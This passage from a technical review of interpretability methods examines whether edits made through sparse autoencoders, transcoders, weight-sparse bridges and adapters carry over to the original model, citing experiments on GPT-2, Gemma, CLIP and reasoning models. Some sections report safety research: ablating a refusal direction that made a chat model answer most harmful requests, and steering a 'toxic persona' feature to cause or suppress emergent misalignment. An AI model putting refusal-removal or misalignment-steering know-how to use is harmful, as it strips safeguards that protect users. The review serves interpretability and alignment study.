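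Ablating the direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while ablating the one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. Adding the chat-list direction made the chat model refuse harmless requests about half the time, compared with less than 5% for the base-list direction. The base dictionary therefore contained usable directions for editing the chat model, but selecting them from the base model's readings gave the wrong ones. The experiment tested only one behaviour in one model. It also fitted the combination of features to a refusal direction that was already known, so it doesn't show that the features alone would have led a researcher to that direction.

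### Steering fine-tuned models with a base model's features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE on models that differed more from the one it was trained on. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, using text from its pre-training data. They then applied it to the finished GPT-4o and to copies fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice.

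They compared each feature's average activation before and after the fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature that is active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its decoder vector made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

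This procedure can tolerate errors in the encoder. Wang and colleagues used the encoder's readings only to make a shortlist, then tested each candidate in the model they wanted to change. They steered by adding multiples of the decoder vector, so the size of an edit did not depend on a reading. The readings did carry some information, since the rise in the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main comparison. But the feature was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, and some of those models gave misaligned answers, which were often partly incoherent.

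Wang and colleagues caution that their fine-tuning was brief, so they expected the model's representations to stay similar. They suggest that longer training may require crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers or models at once.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open models. They chose about 30 candidates per model, mainly by their labels, from the 200 features whose activation rose most after fine-tuning. About 20% of the candidates produced misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

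How much a feature's activation had risen did not predict how well it would steer. Its label was a better predictor. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with random features from the same top 200. Averaged over features, the best misalignment rate was 0.06% to 0.20% for the random features and 2.2% to 4.6% for those chosen by label. The features that best produced misalignment in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it from models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice.

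The fine-tuning method may also matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Drake and Eberstadt's finding that LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, made a 32-billion-parameter model use a misaligned persona, while training all the weights on the same data did not. Subtracting a persona direction might therefore do little to reduce misalignment in the fully fine-tuned model. However, the paper also reports that removing a persona direction throughout full fine-tuning cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%.

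If a base dictionary no longer fits, adapting it may be enough. *SharedSAE* (2026) froze the features of a dictionary shared by several models and trained a new encoder and decoder to connect Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to them. The reconstruction quality was within 1% of that of an SAE trained only on that model. This result concerns reconstruction and shared feature meanings, and doesn't show whether edits carry over equally well.

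### A replacement model that reads its own outputs

In a replacement model, errors build up over the layers even on a familiar prompt. Suppose every transcoder adds an error of length 1 in the same direction, and each layer multiplies the error it receives by g. After 12 layers, the total error is

1 + g + g² + … + g¹¹

This is 4.7 if g is 0.8, 12 if g is 1, and about 40 if g is 1.2. Real errors partly cancel because they point in different directions. But each encoder was trained on accurate inputs, so the error it adds may grow as its inputs get worse. A feature can activate when it shouldn't and write a large vector that causes errors in later encoders.

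Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, measured the effect in the 12-layer image half of CLIP. It has one token position for each patch of an image, plus a summary position that CLIP uses to produce its answer. They trained CLTs on the original model's activations, then replaced MLPs in a range of layers, with each CLT layer taking its input from what the earlier ones had produced. The table gives classification accuracy for one version of CLIP.

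| MLP layers replaced | Positions | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.65% | 80.42% |
| Last two | All | 61.20% | 80.58% |
| Last five | All | 62.08% | 80.44% |
| Last nine | All | 54.84% | 75.36% |
| All twelve | All | 51.12% | 68.90% |
| All twelve | Summary position only | 61.74% | 80.86% |

Replacing late layers gives errors fewer steps to build up. It is also an easy test, because the last MLP's outputs at the patch positions cannot affect the answer. Replacing only the summary position works even in all 12 layers, probably because the original MLPs still process the patches, so the summary position keeps receiving mostly accurate information through attention. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that it also works because the CLT builds the summary from features at many layers, so an error at any one of them matters less.

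When every layer was replaced, PLTs did slightly better than CLTs, with accuracies of 53.89% on CIFAR-100 and 70.10% on ImageNet-100. The CLTs' cross-layer features therefore did not prevent errors from building up. The study measured accuracy, which is a weaker test than agreement with the original model. With the last five layers replaced, for example, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose slightly, so the replacement model must have classified some images differently from the original.

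These errors can make an edit inaccurate if a researcher takes feature activations from the replacement model's run. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 in that run, but the encoder would compute 2 from the original model's activations. If the researcher tries to remove the feature from the original model by subtracting 3 times its decoder vector, its activation becomes −1 instead of 0. Taking activations from the original model's run avoids this error, as does a local replacement model, which uses activations recorded from that run. Neither approach makes the surrogate's predictions after the edit accurate, and these predictions get worse over later layers.

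### Warning signs before an edit

The most direct check is to measure the FVU at the layer and token positions of the planned edit and compare it with its usual range on the training data. An average over the whole prompt can hide a local failure. In the malware request, for example, the errors were concentrated on the scrambled words, and a long ordinary passage before them would have lowered the average.

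Another check is to replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. This check can disagree with FVU. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large set of open SAEs for Gemma 2, applied SAEs trained on the 9-billion-parameter base model to its chat version. Prediction loss rose almost as little as with SAEs trained on the chat model, but the FVU looked worse. One proposed explanation is that the base SAEs miss some chat-specific features that have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, the high FVU would not matter to someone who only wants to preserve the model's fluency, but someone editing a chat-specific behaviour could not rely on the small rise in loss.

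After fine-tuning, a researcher can search the changed model for relevant features again and compare the two lists. In the refusal experiment, an overlap of 5 features out of 64 would have been a clear warning before any edit. Even a large overlap wouldn't show that the features affect the behaviour.

A replacement model's FVU has to be measured while the model runs on its own outputs. When Chatzoudis and colleagues measured the CLTs in the table on the original model's activations, the average FVU was only about 0.09 on CIFAR-100 and 0.10 on ImageNet-100. It would have been hard to predict from those values that replacing all the MLPs would lower accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

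A faithful reconstruction can also contain many features that are irrelevant to the task. In the image-steering study, amplifying every active feature raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.96% to 68.08% in a version of CLIP that divides images into smaller patches. When Chatzoudis and colleagues used the true labels of similar images to decide which features to strengthen or weaken, accuracy reached 85.40%. Steering with the same labels but no SAE reached 84.12%, so most of this gain came from the labels. The comparison still shows that a good reconstruction is little help in choosing which features to edit.

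All of these checks describe the model before the edit, and a strong edit can itself create activations that the encoder has never seen.

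## Edits that push the original model into unusual internal states

An edit can create an off-distribution activation, an internal state unlike those the original model reaches on ordinary inputs. Later layers still compute an output from it, sometimes through neurons or directions that ordinary inputs never activate. If that output matches the surrogate's prediction, the edit appears to have transferred, but the match isn't evidence that the original model normally works the way the surrogate does.

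### How a dormant pathway can give the right answer

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. A network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The input x affects the output through h₃. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input but changing it would change the output. The unit h₁ is disconnected, meaning that it varies with x but does not affect the output.

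Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and wants it to act as if the input were 5. Copying h₃ from a run on 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Now suppose the researcher instead copies only the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). The edited activation is

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again, but h₃ still equals 1. The edit works because h₁ differs between the two runs and v links h₁ to h₂, so the difference activates the dormant unit. No ordinary input makes h₂ equal 2 while h₃ equals 1.

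Distributed alignment search (DAS) would have no reason to prefer h₃ to v, because both give the right answer on every swap.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model completes prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Earlier research had traced this behavior to attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal the name position to ignore, and to later heads that use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but contributes little.

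They used DAS to find one direction for this signal among the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream. Along each direction, they copied in the component from a prompt with the names in the opposite order, which should make the model answer "John". The table shows what share of the model's preference for the right name (measured in logits) each edit removed on average, and how often the answer changed.

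| What they copied | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron space, called its null space, don't affect its output. Removing the null-space part of the MLP direction removed most of the effect, as it would if that part acted as h₁. The residual stream has no fully disconnected directions, so the researchers instead removed the part of the residual-stream direction that the three most important later heads don't read from, which made little difference.

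Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Some disconnected direction varies with the signal between those components because the MLP's neurons respond to it, and some dormant direction can reproduce the signal because the output weights can write in any direction.

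In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that this geometry is common but reject the word "illusion". Natural activations vary in directions that don't affect the next layer, so even a good direction will usually have a null-space part. They demonstrate this on the three-unit network, whose output depends only on changes along (0, 2, 1). The part of the live direction (0, 0, 1) along this line is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only that part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine fails the test.

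However, this result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1. They expect rescaling to make the result worse, but it restores the full output of 5. The rescaled test also gives 5 for v, because only one direction in this network affects the output. Both directions lose most of their effect without rescaling and none with it, so this network can't be used to tell whether the test works.

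Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the edit changes only 4% of answers. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove half of the preference without changing any behaviour. GPT-2's average preference for the right name is much stronger, at about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of it in logits would leave about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a reduction of that size is a lot for one component, since several components often share a signal.

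The objection is stronger for a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction may only mean "return the other answer" and would probably not work for other facts. The experiment can still show that an edit can work without revealing where a fact is stored, which was the main lesson Makelov and colleagues drew.

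The two groups agree on the measurements but still disagree about how to interpret them. Wu and colleagues reproduced the results, changing 70% of answers with a residual-stream direction and 4% with an MLP direction. The MLP could contain two directions that both carry the name position but normally cancel out, and the edit would then separate them. Makelov and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely, because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP on such a path, including one with random weights. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

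### Harmless and pernicious divergence

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how often interventions create unusual activations. They tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding a difference of means, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and swapping subspaces with a variant of DAS. They compared altered and natural activations by earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. The SAE test involved no feature edit, so it measured only the effect of dropping the reconstruction error.

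An edit can push the model into an unusual internal state even when the edited values are copied from real runs. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes avoids this for every swap.

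They call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the claim the researcher wants to make. The simplest case is a change in the null space of the next layer. Another is a change in the magnitude of a variable that affects the output only through its sign. If this variable is normally 1 when a second variable is low and 5 when the second is high, a swap can combine 1 with a high value of the second. This combination never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because 1 and 5 have the same sign.

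A divergence is pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, or if it sets up a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. Their example is a layer with three ReLU neurons whose outputs add up to a score, with a positive score meaning class A:

n₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Class A has two natural activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation gives the last two rows.

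| Activation | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change class B to class A. The edit in the third row works only through n₃, which is inactive on every natural activation. The edit in the last row works through n₁, as natural class A activations do, but it produces an activation just as unusual as the one in the third row.

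To show how an edit can cause trouble in other contexts, Grant and colleagues add a class C, whose score depends on n₃ and a separate context signal. After the edit in the third row, the network still outputs A when the signal is weak, but it switches to C once the signal passes 0.75, instead of 1 without the edit. A researcher who tested only weak signals would miss this change, and testing every context is infeasible.

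Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the edit is used to support. Even a null-space change, which cannot affect a layer's output, can mislead someone who studies how individual weights contribute to that output. The edit in the third row is evidence that adding this vector can make the network answer A, but not that the network normally recognises A this way. The same distinction settles part of the dispute over GPT-2. The MLP direction can influence the answer, but that doesn't show that the MLP normally carries the name position.

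To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS. For each swap, they take natural activations from inputs that already have the intended combination of variable values, and average them to get a target t. If ĥ is the edited activation, the extra term is

½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)

where cos is the cosine similarity. This counterfactual latent loss rewards edits that land near a state the model reaches naturally. On a 7-billion-parameter model, giving it a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the share of swaps that produced the predicted answer.

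They also used a small network trained on artificial data to test a version that applies the loss only to the subspaces DAS has identified as causal. Compared with ordinary DAS training, the distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 99.7% to 99.9%. The learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training. The loss needs labels for the variables and natural examples of each combination, which were scarce in the language-model task. It also reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, so a small remaining divergence could still activate a hidden pathway.

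### Detecting the wrong mechanism

Researchers can't usually tell which successful edits are pernicious, because they don't know all of a model's pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is always silent unless an intervention activates it. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing verbs that agree with their subjects and choosing "he" or "she". If an edit gave the intended answer only while the planted units were switched on, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

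Some of the planted units wrote directly to the output, some drove one existing neuron, and some drove 64. The hardest to detect drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

Liu and Chen tested several detectors on the edited activation itself, including its distance to the nearest natural activation, its distance from the local plane of natural activations, and its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. They also tested an algorithm from Grant and colleagues that isolates the unusual part of the edited activation, adds it to natural activations, and checks whether the output changes.

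Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), records the range of each later MLP neuron's activation on natural runs that give the same answer, then repeats the edited run with every such neuron clamped to its range. The score is how much clamping reduces the preference for the answer, divided by the typical preference on natural runs. A variant first moves each layer's activations towards similar natural ones.

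The table gives the range of scores across models and tasks, for successful edits only. A score is the chance that the detector ranks an edit that succeeded through the wrong mechanism above a genuine success, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Some neurons outside their range | All neurons within their range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
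| Distance from local plane | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Algorithm from Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with natural activations as a guide | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance was often worse than guessing because wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Distance also fails to identify harmless changes. In a test on a small artificial network, distance thresholds that caught 90% of pernicious edits also flagged 93% to nearly 100% of harmless null-space edits, compared with 4% for the algorithm from Grant and colleagues and none for HPC.

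The HPC scores in the middle column are high partly by construction, because clamping neurons to their natural range does nearly the same thing as switching off the planted units. Liu and Chen treat these scores as an upper bound. The last column is the more realistic test, and no detector passed it reliably. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, none did clearly better than chance.

DAS readily used the planted pathways. When it was trained on the pronoun task with any of the more visible pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on them. On verb agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most about 7%, though it was higher in the larger models. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions containing most of the genuine signal, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of pronoun examples, mostly through planted pathways. A high success rate for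 a trained direction is therefore weak evidence about the model's natural mechanism.

These experiments don't show how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models. When Liu and Chen applied HPC to the models without planted units, at most 0.8% of successes from standard methods, including difference-of-means edits at up to five times their normal size, depended heavily on neurons outside their range. The exception was DAS on Qwen2.5-7B when they barred it from its usual direction. About 30% of its verb-agreement successes (49 of 154 in one setting) then depended on out-of-range neurons.

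The low rates are reassuring about individual neurons on these short, simple tasks. But when all neurons stayed within their ranges, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that came from a wrong mechanism, so it would have missed nearly all pathways of that kind.

### Extreme edits in a toy network

Extreme edits can also make it harder to compare explanations. A toy experiment compared two subcircuits, each a subset of the nodes in a small network, as explanations of that network. Both matched the network's outputs equally well, even on noisy and unfamiliar inputs. When the experimenter set shared nodes to values from their normal range, one subcircuit tracked the full network slightly better.

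With much larger values, most candidate subcircuits passed the test, and this gap didn't widen. This is probably because the nodes use tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. For example, tanh(1) is 0.76, but tanh(5) and tanh(10) are both almost exactly 1, so different subcircuits end up in the same state.

Edits to nodes outside the subcircuits had the opposite result. Setting these nodes to normal values had little effect on the behaviour, as expected if they are irrelevant, but extreme values made every candidate fail. This shows that the excluded nodes can affect the output, as a dormant unit can, but not that they matter on ordinary inputs. The test with normal values could distinguish between the two explanations, but neither extreme test could.

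### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to replace activations only with values from other real runs. Causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about circuits, does this by resampling. Resampling is safest when the researcher replaces the entire residual stream at a position, because that state occurred in a real run. But this changes everything stored there, so it can't isolate one feature. Replacing a single feature or direction is more specific but can create a combination that never occurs in real runs. Resampling also can't test values that no available prompt produces.

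Another option is to move the edited activation back towards natural ones. Liu and Chen cite work by Luo and colleagues, who trained a diffusion model on activations and used it to correct steered ones. This requires training another model, and the correction can undo the edit. In the three-neuron example, both edited activations have the same nearest point between the two natural class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and its score is 0. The correction removes the false success through n₃, but it also removes the success through n₁, which class A normally uses.

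Checking distance takes less computation. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library for studying reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Its patching tool measures the Mahalanobis distance of each patched activation from those on ordinary data. If the activation is far away, the tool labels the patch harmless when its effect is small and pernicious when it is large. But effect size is a poor guide to mechanism, because a genuine edit can also have a large effect. The tool would also miss edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism but stay close to natural activations, and such edits were common in Liu and Chen's experiments. Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation.

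HPC requires an extra run for each edit, plus enough natural runs to establish the normal ranges. It works only when there is a clear choice between answers, so it doesn't apply directly to open-ended text. Liu and Chen's version covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it misses pathways through attention or at other positions. Self-repair can also distort the score, because later layers may respond to the clamping.

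Liu and Chen also tried penalising unusual downstream activity while training DAS. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, with the more visible pathways, the penalty lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89% and cut the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. But when they barred DAS from the genuine directions, 92–100% of the remaining successes still used planted pathways. The penalty can steer training towards the natural mechanism, but only if DAS is able to search the directions that mechanism uses.

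## Surrogates trained so that edits carry over

Most of the surrogates described so far learn to copy activations or layer outputs, and researchers check afterwards whether edits transfer. Surrogates can also be trained to match the original model's response to edits. Jacobian matching does this for tiny changes at a single layer. Other methods run parts of the surrogate and the original model together and penalise wrong results. Some also learn the translation t, which turns an edit to the surrogate into an edit to the original.

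### Dictionaries trained on their downstream effects

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the SAE's usual training target. They insert the reconstruction ĥ into the original model, run the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and minimise

KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖a‖₁

where y is the original's output distribution and ŷ is the distribution with ĥ in place of h. This loss doesn't penalise the SAE for omitting parts of h that later layers ignore. The table compares three SAEs for the middle of GPT-2 small.

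| What the SAE has to match | Active features per token | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| The final output | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| The final output and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained only on the output needs far fewer features than the ordinary SAE for the same loss, but its activations at every later layer were much further from the original network's. Two runs with different random seeds also learned quite different features. Apparently, many different activations can make the frozen layers produce the right output, and some may do so through pathways that ordinary inputs don't use.

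Adding the squared error at all later layers to the loss mostly fixed both problems (last row of the table). It brought the later activations about as close to the original's as an ordinary SAE does, and the features became consistent between runs. Training on downstream effects took 2 to 3.5 times as long. These measurements all come from unedited runs, so they don't show whether edits to the features transfer.

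### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built a surrogate that is a whole language model. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, which are single coordinates of the residual stream. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero.

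To find the circuit for a task, they delete as many parts of the model as possible while keeping its loss on the task below a target. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss. One circuit predicts whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. An early MLP produces one signal that marks the opening quote and another that gives its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the string. Individual weights are also easier to explain in sparse models. An automated method in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for up to 20–30% of the influential nonzero weights in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in dense ones.

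A sparse model trained separately is a different network, so its circuits needn't exist in any dense model. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models together with bridges to an existing dense model, with one bridge before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder f that turns the dense activation h into a sparse activation, and a decoder g that turns the sparse activation z back into a dense one. The decoder is linear, so a bridge is like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's channels.

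Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training minimises three terms, summed over every bridge i:

- **Translation error.** NMSE(fᵢ(hᵢ), zᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(zᵢ), hᵢ), where NMSE is the normalised squared error.
- **Dense to sparse.** The dense model runs up to bridge i, fᵢ translates its activation, and the sparse model computes the rest. The loss is the KL divergence between the result and the dense model's own output.
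- **Sparse to dense.** The sparse model runs first, gᵢ translates its activation, and the dense model finishes. The loss again measures divergence from the dense model's output.

A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLP layers. Each of the eight can come from either model, so there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The losses cover only runs that switch models once, which Gao and colleagues describe as a first-order approximation to training on all 256.

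To convert an edit, they pick a channel in the sparse model and run two prompts that differ in the property of interest. If the channel's value is z on the first prompt and z′ on the second, the edit to the dense model is

h̃ = h + α(z′ − z)g_c

where g_c is the decoder's vector for that channel and α runs from 0 (no edit) to 1 (the full difference). They do this at every token position. Because they edit values after normalisation, while the bridges work on values before it, they first rescale the bridge's weights by the typical ratio between the two models' activation sizes.

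They tested two edits on one four-layer dense model. The first moved a channel for quote type, at the input to the last attention layer, from its double-quote value towards its single-quote value. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. The second used a channel at the input to the last MLP that is strongly negative on lines starting with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. On code ending in "return True", moving this channel towards its value for "while True" raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply.

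Gao and colleagues call the editing "at least partially successful" and give these results only as curves on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 0.1% to 1% looks as large as one from 10% to 100%. They also chose both channels by hand, and both are near the end of the model, so few dense layers had to respond correctly. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, they still call the results on dense models preliminary.

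### How much of the work the bridge does

None of the bridge losses includes an edit. Since g is linear, a bridge that translates two whole activations correctly also translates their difference correctly. But an edit to one channel uses only one part of that difference, and the losses don't measure whether each part is translated correctly on its own.

An edit may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the sparse model. If we replaced the sparse model with a list of labels, 1 for a single quote and 0 for a double quote, we could fit a linear decoder from the labels to the dense activations. The decoder's vector would be the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of quote. Adding it could easily make the dense model switch quotes, even though a list of labels computes nothing. The quote edit is therefore good evidence that the dense model uses information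 about quote type, but weak evidence that it computes or copies this information as the sparse circuit does.

Gao and colleagues report only how the edits changed the output. Testing an intermediate step would be more informative. In the sparse circuit, one signal gives the quote's position and another gives its type. If the dense model works the same way, a translated edit to the position signal should stop some attention head in the dense model from attending to the quote, while leaving the information about the quote's type intact.

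*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) trains a map that uses a circuit in a small model to select components in a large one. The loss rewards selections that preserve the large model's output. Without a penalty on the number of components, the map could preserve that output by selecting every component, whatever the small model contained. Even with the penalty, the map could learn which large-model components matter for the training tasks without using much from the small model. Scrambling the small model's circuit and checking whether the selections get worse would test for this.

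Gao and colleagues also found evidence of shared mechanisms that doesn't depend on a bridge. One sparse circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all previous tokens. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. However, the prediction was about inputs, not internal edits, and other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

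The circuits may not even describe the sparse model correctly. Drori (2026) repeated the method on models trained on simple stories in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed a nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The task was to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit for a real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes. Some nodes also changed their role, including one that identified questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

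Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse weights, and suspects that the circuits were less faithful because deleted nodes were set to zero. Gao and colleagues set them to their averages instead. Researchers should therefore check what a channel does in the full sparse model before translating an edit to that channel through a bridge.

Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They suggest reducing this by training bridged models only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. For simple edits like the two they tested, researchers could start with a difference of averages in the dense model, which would take far less computation. Using a sparse model is worth the extra computation only if it also reveals how the behaviour is computed.

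### Transcoder adapters for reasoning models

A learned map is unnecessary if the surrogate uses the same activation space as the original model. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, took this approach to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They wanted to know what reasoning training had changed in an existing base model. At each layer, their surrogate keeps the reasoning model's attention but replaces its MLP with the base model's MLP plus a small transcoder T, called an adapter:

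MLP(base)(h) + T(h) ≈ MLP(reasoning)(h)

The training loss combines the error in the hidden states, the divergence in the final output, a sparsity penalty, and bridging losses like those of Gao and colleagues. The bridging losses are computed by running one model up to some layer and passing its activations straight to the other model.

On text from a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the surrogate's most likely next token differed from the original's on 9.2% to 13.6% of tokens, depending on how sparse the adapter was. With the base MLPs and no adapter, it differed on 28.5%.

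Hu and colleagues also trained an adapter without the bridging losses. The error in its hidden states remained very low. But when they replaced some of the reasoning model's layers with adapter layers, the output diverged more than it did with the adapter trained on the full loss, especially when they replaced the final layers.

Small errors can have this effect because reconstruction error, like FVU, weights all directions equally, regardless of how much each affects the output. The result for the final layers suggests another cause. Without the bridging losses, each adapter layer receives only activations that earlier adapter layers have distorted, so it may learn to correct their mistakes. If it then receives exact activations from the reasoning model, the correction introduces an error. A surrogate that has to work as part of the original model therefore needs to be trained in that role,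 and not only on reconstruction, even when its reconstruction looks nearly perfect.

Hu and colleagues then tested an edit in the reasoning model itself. They selected 5,623 adapter features, about 2.5% of the total. Most promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", and the rest are active on formatting tokens in the prompt. Removing these features from the surrogate cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of its answers. Accuracy fell on only one of four benchmarks, from 26% to 20%.

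If the adapter were exact, subtracting the features' output from the reasoning model would have the same effect as removing the features from the surrogate. In practice, subtracting all of it made the reasoning model incoherent. Subtracting half shortened its answers, as removing the features had in the surrogate, but reduced accuracy somewhat more. The difference may come from small errors adding up across thousands of features edited together at many layers.

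A drop in the use of "wait" would be weak evidence by itself, because Hu and colleagues chose most of the features because they promote such words. The shorter answers with little loss of accuracy are stronger evidence. The attribution graphs also indicate that the formatting features help activate the features for "wait". Adding both groups to a model with no other adapter features restored the full rate of "wait", while adding either group alone had much less effect. Hu and colleagues tested this interaction only in the surrogate, so it is unknown whether the reasoning model works the same way.

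The losses on the final output and the bridges roughly tripled the training compute. That increase is modest compared with weight-sparse models, but the adapter explains only how fine-tuning changed the MLPs, not the base model's MLPs or any of the attention.

### Training on counterfactual inputs

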